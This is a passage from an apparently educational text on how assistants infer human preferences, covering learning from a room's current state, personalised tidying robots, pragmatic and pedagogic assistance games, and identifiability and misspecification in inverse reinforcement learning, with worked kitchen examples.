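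In our example, the assistant learns much less from the intact vase if it doesn't know the time span. Suppose it considers it equally likely that the vase has survived ten crossings or that it arrived this morning and has survived none. An intact vase then has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.520 = 0.760 if the person cares and almost exactly 0.5 if they don't. The assistant's belief that they care is only 0.603, compared with 0.9996 when it was sure of the ten crossings. A layer of dust around the vase's base might therefore be more useful evidence than the vase itself, because it shows how long the vase has been there.

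Parts of a room with a long history may also conflict because they reflect what people wanted at different times, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out. An exercise bike in the hall, for example, may be left over from a resolution someone made three years ago.

RLSP also treats the present state as the end of the person's plan. An assistant that arrives while somebody is painting the kitchen would find every plate on the living-room floor and might infer that the plates belong there. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its algorithm infers a person's goal from a snapshot taken partway through a task, assuming that the snapshot could have been taken at any moment. In one snapshot, a player stands next to a green key, and both people and the algorithm infer that the player wants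 the blue gem behind a locked door.

Their method traces possible histories backwards from the snapshot, much as computer graphics programs trace light from the camera back to its source. It needed only ten sampled histories per goal. An earlier method, which simulated complete histories and discarded those that did not match the snapshot, needed more than 300,000 per goal in a grid of 49 squares.

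### Simulating backwards in larger worlds

RLSP has to keep track of every state, which is impossible for a robot with moving joints. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, also solve this by working backwards. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to guess which action the person has just taken and another to guess the state before that action. By alternating between the two, it can build a plausible past from a single state. It then runs forward again from the start of that past, choosing actions that suit its current estimate of the reward. The update is

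change in θ ∝ average features of the backward histories − average features of the forward ones

Suppose the current estimate is that the person wants the vase broken. In the forward histories the person then breaks it, but in the backward ones it is intact, because they have to end in the state the robot sees. The update therefore raises the reward for an intact vase. Deep RLSP learns its features from unlabelled experience, but its reward is still a weighted sum of them. With a more flexible reward function, a single state would give so little information that the algorithm might reward only that exact state.

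Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies. They took one state from an expert's behaviour, ran Deep RLSP on it, and measured how well the resulting policy did the expert's task. They also tried a much simpler method that ignores history and rewards any state that resembles the observed one. As a share of the expert's score, the average results were:

| Task, learned from one state | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only |
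|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 30% | 1% |
| Two-legged "cheetah" running forwards | 35% | 49% |
| The same cheetah running backwards | 43% | 93% |

These are averages of three runs, and most of them varied widely. The running tasks don't show much about reading the past, because each state included the speed of every joint, and those speeds already reveal most of what a body in mid-stride is doing. A cheetah balancing on its front leg is stronger evidence. Deep RLSP learned a slightly erratic version of this from a single state, while relying on simple resemblance produced nothing like it. Jumping was harder and took 50 states to match closely. Lindner and colleagues found the backward-looking networks difficult to train and simulated at most ten steps into the past, far short of the years that go into arranging a home.

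### Homes that people have already arranged

Researchers who build tidying robots look for patterns in how somebody has arranged their things and use these to place new ones, without simulating how the arrangement came about. *My House, My Rules* (2021) describes an early system, NeatNet, which summarises a person's arrangement as a list of numbers and uses what people with similar numbers did to predict where that person would put an object. Its data came from 75 people.

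In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange objects in pictures of fridges, pantries and other furniture. Each person made six arrangements, and a model completed one of them given the other five. The best model used a language model to combine the past arrangements with what was already on the shelves, and it put 59% of objects exactly where the person had. A model given one past arrangement placed 44% correctly, and one given only the current shelves placed 31% correctly on unfamiliar kinds of furniture. The models differed in other ways, so the extra evidence can't explain the whole gap. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current ones would probably do better.

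Exact matches may be too strict a test. One person, who wanted the peanut butter next to the bread, put it on different shelves in different arrangements. When 108 other people ranked the models' arrangements, few of the differences between models were statistically significant, which suggests that people accept many reasonable placements.

Because these systems don't model how objects got where they are, they can mistake an accident for a preference. Ramachandruni and Chernova give the example of a coffee mug left in the fridge. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) describes a system that learns from one person's past arrangements and consults a language model only when its two best guesses are close. It can also classify an object as not belonging in the room. To test the effect of accidents, Collin and Ayub misplaced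 one object in five. The system's accuracy hardly changed, but it was only 33% in the comparable tidy rooms, and a language model had invented both the homes and the preferences. On the data from real people, the system reached 61%.

An arrangement also doesn't show why things are where they are. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, propose four reasons: an object fits the space, it is within easy reach, it is near things people use with it, or it is where most people would look for it. They score an arrangement on each and add up the scores, with weights that differ from person to person. Several of these reasons could explain a mug beside the kettle. If the person buys a new kettle and puts it across the room, a robot needs to know which reason mattered before it can decide whether to move the mug. To get the weights, Fashae and colleagues had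 63 people arrange a kitchen and a living room on a screen, then rate statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine".

### Why the inferred reward favours leaving things alone

RLSP assumes that the person has already arranged the room to suit themselves, so the reward it infers will usually rate the present state highly. A robot that maximised only this reward would mostly do nothing. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. It is a serious limitation for a household robot, because people want the robot to change things. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it.

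Part of the problem is accounting for effort. Suppose there are dirty cups on the counter, and washing them is worth either 2 or −2 to the person, who may like to keep them handy. The assistant initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the person wanting them washed. If it ignores the effort of washing up, seeing the dirty cups lowers this probability to 0.351, so it leaves them alone. If it knows that the effort would have reduced the person's reward by 3, the probability falls only to 0.746, and washing the cups has an expected reward of 0.99. The dirty cups show that a clean counter wasn't worth the person's own effort, but a robot can clean it without any effort from the person. RLSP's reward function depends only on states, so RLSP can account for effort only through the time an action takes.

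Adding the specified reward to the inferred one, as in the grid worlds, gives the robot a reason to act. But the two are almost bound to conflict, since the inferred reward favours leaving the room as it is and the specified reward favours changing it. Shah and Krasheninnikov call the sum a simple heuristic and would prefer the robot to notice such conflicts and ask Alice about them. They also suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she was careful not to disturb. The robot could then take the same care without adopting her goal, so if it were told to go to the purple door, it would not also try to repeat her walk to the black one.

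The dissertation's remedy is to place the robot in an assistance game, where it uses the state of the room only to form a prior belief, which later interaction can change. Suppose the robot mistakenly ignored effort, so its belief that the person wants the cups washed is 0.351. The person then starts washing a cup, which is ten times as likely if they want the cups clean as if they don't. The robot's belief rises to 0.844, and it can wash the rest.

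This works only if the assistant keeps a full belief, as the slower sampling version of the algorithm does, rather than RLSP's single best estimate. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot use the full belief to find features it is unsure about, or features where the room and the instructions conflict, and ask Alice about them.

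## When the person acts in order to be understood

The people who walked round the vase did not know that a robot would later learn from their actions. Someone in a kitchen with an assistant usually knows that it is watching, and may choose actions partly to teach it. Researchers call such a person pedagogic. They call an assistant pragmatic if it interprets people's actions as partly meant to teach it, and literal if it assumes that people act as if they were alone.

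Our tea drinker needs both the kettle and the tea tin, and if they are alone, it doesn't matter which they fetch first. But if the assistant is watching, fetching the kettle leaves its belief at 0.5, while reaching for the tin raises it to 0.881, enough for the assistant to set out the teapot. The tin is therefore the better first move. This might be true even if the tin were on a high shelf and awkward to get down first, as long as having the teapot ready made up for the trouble.

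### Why an expert's demonstration can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that doing a task as well as possible can be the wrong way to demonstrate it, even when the robot expects the person to do so. Their proof uses the paperclips and staples from earlier, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

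A person who ignored the robot would make two staples if θ was below 0.5 and two paperclips if it was above. They would have no reason to make one of each unless θ was exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this. When it sees two staples, it knows only that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, so it makes 90 staples. When it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. For a person with θ = 0.49, the total rewards are

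- two staples: 2 × 0.51 + 90 × 0.51 = 46.92
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 on their own two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. Once the robot knows the person acts this way, it still makes the same things in response, so neither can do better by changing what they do.

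Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this with a simulated person who steered a robot around a grid with rewards in several places. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was but little else. A demonstration designed to teach visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after seeing the teaching demonstrations. The robot was literal, meaning it didn't expect to be taught, but the teaching still helped. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the person made a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that led to the same path.

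### When the assistant expects to be taught

If the assistant knows that the person is teaching, it can learn more from the same action. But the person's best action then depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of policies in which the two fit together. The person is still Boltzmann-rational, but the value of an action now also depends on the assistant's belief b:

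π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) b(θ)

Q includes the reward the pair can expect later, when the assistant acts on its new belief b′. So Q depends on b′, b′ depends on π_H, and π_H depends on Q. A solution in which all three are consistent is called a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, and Fisac and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the end of the task. They assume the person can work out what the assistant currently believes, and they treat any misjudgement as noise.

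In their example, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, and the salad also needs spinach. On the second turn the person does nothing. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it carries on believing in the salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. The person does the same thing in both cases. With four recipes, the pair made the right one this often:

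| Person's β | Literal robot, person acts as if alone | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The equilibrium was slow to compute until Malik and colleagues found the shortcut mentioned earlier. They take a plan σ for the robot, which fixes its present action a_R and a further plan v(a_H) for each thing the person might do. A person who knows θ can then work out the value of each of their own actions directly:

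Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α(s′, v(a_H))

α(s, σ) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

Here s includes θ, and α(s, σ) is the value of following plan σ from s. The person's choice is now part of the calculation for each plan, so the robot only has to search over its own actions. With three recipes and two ingredients, this took 0.11 seconds instead of 395. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory. The method also works when the person isn't perfectly rational, as long as the model of their choices is based on Q_H.

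A problem can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose there is a red button and a blue button, and the person wants the robot to pick up either a red object or a blue one. Pressing red for red works, but pressing red for blue works equally well if the person and the robot both expect it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, and that robots would need to do the same. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that even when the person chooses the single best action for each goal, two goals can share the same best action, and the assistant then can't tell them apart.

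### A limit on literal inference

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, shows how badly a literal assistant can misunderstand someone. A person and an assistant build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block, then the assistant places the fourth. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point, and each misplaced block loses 1.

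Suppose the person wants the low shape, and the assistant's prior belief in it is b. The most informative move is to put a block at the side. Someone who wanted the low shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, since they could equally well start with the top. The literal assistant's belief in the low shape after this move is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

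The assistant reaches this upper limit only if it assumes that the person makes no mistakes. With b = 0.2, the limit is 0.33, so the assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely. It puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with the top instead, the assistant becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side. The person gets the wrong shape whatever they do whenever b is below 1/3.

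Lazarski and Fisac's solution has the assistant reason through four levels:

- H0 is a solitary person who pursues their own goal and ignores the assistant.
- R1 is a literal assistant that assumes the person is H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic person who predicts how R1 would respond to each move, and chooses with that in mind.
- R3 is a pragmatic assistant that assumes the person is H2.

R1 and H2 exist only in R3's calculations. R3 assumes that R1 is slightly noisy, with its own β. If that is 1 and the prior is 0.2, R1 follows a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time, and follows a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. The person's moves then have these values:

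| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

When the solitary person wanted the tall shape, they had no reason to prefer either move. H2 has a reason to put the block on top, because that makes R1 certain that H2 wants the tall shape. R3 can therefore take a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the low shape, and its belief in the low shape approaches 1 as the person's β grows.

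The escape is less certain when the person makes more mistakes. In this example, R3's belief reaches 0.71 if the person's β is 5, but it stays below 0.5 if their β is under about 2.7. The escape also depends on R1's noise, because a perfectly rational R1 would always complete the tall shape, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either move. If R1's β is 10, the moves differ so little that the person's β would have to be about 545 for R3 to build the low shape.

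Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game only for a restricted class of games, which they call action-separable. In these games, no action by H2 is best for more than one goal, and the pair can signal the goal and still earn as much as if the assistant had known it from the start. The proof applies in the limit where H2 and R1 make no mistakes, with H2's β growing fast enough to keep up with R1's. For games in this class, the computation takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each party.

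The blocks meet both conditions. A kitchen where tea drinkers and coffee drinkers can each fetch their tin first at no extra effort might meet them too. The paperclip game does not, because the person with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 to send their signal. A kitchen with twenty drinks and five first moves doesn't either, because some drinks would have to share a move. Lazarski and Fisac leave such cases to future work.

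### Is it safe to expect a lesson?

A pragmatic assistant can go wrong when the person isn't trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and must work out whether it may walk on the grass. Someone trying to show the robot that the grass was allowed would have walked on it, so a pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is off limits, but the person may just have happened to take the pavement.

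Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. pedagogic person, pragmatic assistant
2. pedagogic person, literal assistant
3. literal person, literal assistant
4. literal person, pragmatic assistant

A literal person here is one who acts as if alone. The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal assistant does. Second, a pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does. Third, the literal assistant is the best partner for a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic assistant does. Milli and Dragan conclude that it is safer to interpret a teacher literally than to look for a lesson in the actions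 of someone who isn't teaching.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant is more responsive to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control over the outcome. They don't test this on people who act as if alone, but their example is small enough for us to do so. With b = 0.2 and no mistakes, the average rewards are:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
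|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Both claims hold here. The ranking is the one Milli and Dragan proved, and the pragmatic assistant does worst with a person who acts as if alone, because it misreads half of those who want the tall shape. But the pragmatic assistant always puts its own block at the side, so the person's block determines the shape. Placing it at the side leads to the low shape and placing it on top leads to the tall one, and anyone who knows this can get the shape they want. With the literal assistant, experience doesn't help a person who wants the low shape.

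The theorem also isn't enough to decide which assistant to build, because a designer can't choose which kind of person will use it. The choice depends on how much the pragmatic assistant gains with pedagogic people and loses with others, and the theorem doesn't show which amount is larger. In the table both are 0.4, so the pragmatic assistant is better on average if more than half of people are pedagogic. That threshold would be 78% if b were 0.1 and 14% if b were 0.3.

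Evidence from real people is less favourable to pragmatic assistants. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who had walked through a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them points. Half the people were paid only for their own score. The other half were told that a learner would see their path and that they would also be paid for the learner's score. This second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them. A pragmatic robot and a literal robot then had to infer which colours were safe. The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, but not significantly.

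One reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still above the literal robot's. Real teachers must therefore also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixed model didn't help, even though it fitted the teachers' behaviour far better.

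Milli and Dragan explain how one model can predict actions better than another but be worse for inferring preferences. Suppose tea drinkers sometimes take the tea tin and coffee drinkers sometimes take the coffee tin, but both sometimes fetch the kettle. Accurately predicting how often coffee drinkers take the coffee tin doesn't improve the inference, since only coffee drinkers take it. But when someone fetches the kettle, the inference depends on whether the model is right about which group fetches it more often. In their numerical example, one model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that another does, yet gives the true preferences a lower probability.

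Malik and colleagues' cooking simulations are kinder to the pragmatic robot. They paired each kind of person with each kind of robot, varying whether the person made mistakes and whether the robot expected them. Averaged over these variations, the pairs made the right recipe this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 56% | 55% |
| Pedagogic person | 87% | 98% |

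So the pragmatic robot lost almost nothing when nobody was teaching, and the person's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both robots on a screen. The pragmatic robot did significantly better only in the hardest version, which had five recipes, but ten of the 12 people preferred it. Although participants had been told which robot expected to be taught, many said they had behaved the same way with both, and one described picking ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". Nearly all the participants were young men with technical backgrounds, and each task lasted only two steps.

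The people in Milli and Dragan's data never saw what the robot had learned, so they couldn't notice a misunderstanding and change how they taught. A kitchen assistant works with the same person on many mornings, so Lazarski and Fisac's point about control matters more there. If the assistant gets only one demonstration, from someone who will never see the result, Milli and Dragan's advice to interpret it literally is safer.

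Another option is to find out which kind of person the assistant is working with. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models do this with spoken-style instructions, such as "stack 3 blocks" with no colour given. One simulated speaker leaves out the colour or number only when it is the same as in the last structure, so a model can safely fill it in. With the other speaker, the same guess is right only four times in twelve. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question takes off 5. Guessing therefore earns 10 points with the first speaker and loses 3.3 on average with the second, while asking earns 5 with either, so a model should learn to question only the second speaker. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, did report less confidence with the unreliable speaker, but they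 didn't use this when deciding whether to ask. They either asked both speakers too many questions or guessed when they should have asked.

### Learning a code together

With enough rounds, a person and an assistant could also develop a shared code by trial and error. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who is still finding out which of several options is best while a robot chooses on their behalf. If the person treats their actions purely as messages, the pair can learn as fast as possible. But if the robot decodes the messages differently from how the person encodes them, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

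*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Mark Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for learning such a code. In each of T rounds, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. This makes the assistant's job easier than in the standard assistance game, where it never observes the reward. The measure of failure is called assistance regret:

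regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward earned)

The best pair is chosen with hindsight, and α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Over T rounds, the algorithms keep regret to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. If the two parties agree on a code for switching policies before they start, the order improves to T^(1/2), which is the best possible. Halving the regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds at the T^(3/4) rate, but only four times as many at the T^(1/2) rate. Nobody knows whether the parties can reach the faster rate without agreeing on a code first.

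One difficulty is the number of possible codes. With twenty possible preferences, and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a codebook with one response for each of the person's actions. The person uses whichever entry suits them best. Each new entry adds less value as the codebook grows, and for problems with this property, fast methods can find a solution at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as good as the best one.

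The other difficulty is that the two parties learn separately. The person's algorithm plans a codebook for both of them and follows the person's half. The assistant never sees the codebook, but it learns from experience which response brings the most reward after each action. This works because the person's algorithm rarely changes the codebook, so the assistant has time to learn it. In the faster version, the person communicates each new codebook through a sequence of actions that the assistant knows how to decode.

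To see why no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63%, suppose the person has three gestures, and the assistant can learn to bring one tray in response to each. Each tray has the right equipment for several drinks, so the best code uses the three trays that together cover the most drinks. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, for large cases, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. If a fast learning algorithm could do better, we could run it on any coverage problem and use its score to tell whether the trays can cover everything. That would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP (RP = NP), which most computer scientists think is impossible. This limit applies to the worst case, and small cases, such as a kitchen with two drinks, are easy to solve exactly.

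The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance. If each preference can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, then in some games with three preferences and two signals, every pair of algorithms falls short of the best code by at least T/6.

As before, nobody can program the person to follow their half, and few people would calculate codebooks from a record of their past preferences. The assistant's half is more practical, since the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the reward after each round. But in a real kitchen, it would probably have to get that reward by asking the person to rate every drink.

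## Checking the model of the person

Everything the assistant in our kitchen has learned depends on its model of the person, and parts of that model are bound to be wrong. If the person sometimes picks up the wrong tin by accident, the slips will average out over more mornings. Other errors remain however long the assistant watches. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, the assistant can take a mistake for a preference, and a wrong assumption can make it more confident in the wrong answer every day.

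### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the person brews a pot of tea every morning. Starting the pot has an immediate reward of a, and drinking the tea one step later has a reward of b. With γ at 0.9, brewing has a value of a + 0.9b, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The assistant has watched long enough to know that this value is 2.

One explanation is that a = 2 and b = 0, so the person enjoys making tea and doesn't care about drinking it. Another is that a = −2.5 and b = 5, so making tea is a chore and the person wants the drink. An assistant that made the tea would take away something the person enjoys in the first case and spare them a chore in the second, but the person behaves identically in both.

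These two reward functions differ by potential shaping, the change described earlier that adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward. The person gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving, and the two cancel after discounting. Here h is 5 while the pot is brewing and 0 otherwise.

Under the Boltzmann formula, someone with an all-zero reward would take every action equally often, so the formula rules out that reward unless the person chooses at random. But it can't rule out potential shaping.

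Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much of the reward function remains unknown. They use a close relative of the Boltzmann model called maximum causal entropy, in which the person gets a small bonus for being unpredictable. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown numbers. The person's policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, since the probabilities must sum to one. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In a kitchen with ten states and four actions, perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour would still leave 10 of the 40 numbers free.

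Cao and colleagues also prove that observing someone act on the same reward function under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine that function except for a constant added to all rewards. An impatient person with γ = 0.5 would value brewing at 2 if they enjoy the process and at 0 if they want the drink. An observer can't adjust a person's patience, but the kitchen can change. If the teapot cracks and half the pots of tea leak away, brewing is still worth 2 to someone who enjoys the process. It is now worth −0.25 to someone who wants the drink, and they will usually stop brewing.

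The change has to be large enough to notice. If only one pot in 50 leaks, the second person's value falls from 2 to 1.91, and with β at 1 they brew on 87.1% of mornings instead of 88.1%. An observer would need more than 4,000 mornings to tell that difference from chance. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a small number of well-chosen ones.

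Questions can also separate the two explanations. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. Watching a Boltzmann-rational person leaves potential shaping undetermined, but asking them to compare short pieces of behaviour does not. For example, asking "Would you rather start a pot that somebody else will drink, or do nothing?" isolates a from b. If the answers have Boltzmann noise, such comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. The noise helps because how often the person changes their answer shows how strong the preference is. Comparisons between whole mornings leave much of the ambiguity unresolved. In this respect, a person's answers can reveal more than any number of their actions, though the result depends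 on the noise having exactly this form.

The ambiguity is harmless if a system only has to do the person's job in the same kitchen, since all these reward functions lead to the same behaviour there. But an assistant that works beside the person changes the outcomes of their actions. Suppose a toaster burns the toast half the time, and the person keeps using it because each attempt is worth 2 to them on average. Good toast could be worth 6 and burnt toast −2, or the other way round. If the assistant repairs the toaster, using it is worth 6 under the first reward function and −2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a method can't distinguish such cases, the reward it learns can be practically anything for actions whose outcomes have changed. We can correctly guess that the person prefers good toast, but only by relying on an assumption about people that the assistant didn't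 learn from watching this person.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no change of kitchen can remove. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their skills and biases. If the reward function is R and the planner is p, the person's policy is p(R). The assistant sees only the policy and has to work out both parts. If the person takes the tea tin every morning, all of these fit:

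| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best action | Tea is better than coffee |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst action | Coffee is better than tea |
| Ignores the reward: always takes the tea tin | Anything, including zero everywhere |

Moving the tins doesn't help, because the rational tea lover and the anti-rational coffee lover both go to the tea wherever it is. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry for a single choice, since reversing the signs of both β and Q leaves every probability unchanged. We avoided the problem earlier by taking β to be positive. An assistant that considered both signs equally likely would still assign tea a probability of 0.5, however many mornings it observed.

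Asking people what they want doesn't help either, unless we assume something about how they answer. Saying "Tea, please" is also an action, and an anti-rational person who prefers coffee would say it too.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that the possible harm is large. For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

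When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a planner that ignores the reward is just a copy of the policy, and pairing it with a reward function that is always zero adds almost nothing to the program's length. That explanation is therefore about as simple as possible. The anti-rational explanation only adds two minus signs to the rational one, so it is almost as simple as the rational one.

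A realistic explanation is probably longer than these. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. This last step is an argument, not a proof, and the other steps need a programming language in which the basic operations are short. Accounting for the program's running time doesn't fix the simplicity rule.

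One reply is that we may use what we already know about people before we watch them. If someone picks up the coffee tin, groans and swaps it for the tea, nearly everybody would call the first reach the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Psychologists rely on them when they pay participants for each point scored and assume that the participants want the money. Once the reward is known, any departure from the best behaviour is evidence about the planner.

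A strict sceptic can answer that the groan is also behaviour, and that nobody can check what groans mean without another assumption of the same kind. That is true of all knowledge about other people's wishes, but people still act on such knowledge, for example when they choose a birthday present. Because the data can't supply these assumptions, a developer's assumptions belong in the design, where somebody can examine them.

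Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand. If we could see that her decision depends on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would know she wants to win. But we would first have to know which part of her thinking represents the cards.

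A method can also learn the planner from data if it has tasks in which the person's reward is already known, or if it starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it until it fits. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried both in 2019, using a neural network as the planner and simulated people with systematic biases. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated planning, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. They concluded that assistants would need both data and explicit knowledge about human biases. A later section describes human models fitted to people playing Minecraft.

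### How wrong the model can be

If some assumption about how a person chooses is unavoidable, a developer needs to know how accurate it has to be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish the model f that the assistant assumes from the model g that describes how the person really chooses. If the true reward function is R, the assistant eventually settles on some R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The assumption is accurate enough if R̂ is still good enough to act on.

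An assistant that uses the Boltzmann model can learn a reward function with the right optimal policies even if the model is wrong about how the person acts. This holds with unlimited data, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model in which people always act optimally is not robust to any error, which is a good reason to allow for mistakes even when the person rarely makes them. But people don't always take the best action most often. For example, someone may want to go to bed early but usually watch another episode.

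An assistant may also need to rank policies below the best one, for example because it can't carry out the best one. A wrong β is then the only error in the Boltzmann model that still leaves the assistant with the right ranking. If the assistant assumes a β of 1 and the person's is 3, it will think the gap in value between the tins is 6 when it is really 2. All the gaps grow by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But β still matters in our kitchen, where the assistant treats the gap of 2 as known and must act on very little data.

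None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found no guarantee that small errors in these do little harm, contrary to what they had earlier expected. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward function and the true one.

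This can happen with the teapot. Suppose the assistant assumes that γ is 0.9 when the person's is really 0.91. It finds that brewing is worth 2 and settles on a = 902 and b = −1000, which fit because 902 − 900 = 2. At the real discount rate, these rewards would make brewing worth 902 − 910 = −8, so the assistant would conclude that the person is better off without the pot.

No sensible developer would accept such a reward function, so one remedy is to limit b. If b must lie between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the value of brewing by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward must be within the limits. Their theorem is about what a method can guarantee when almost any reward is possible, not how large the error will usually be.

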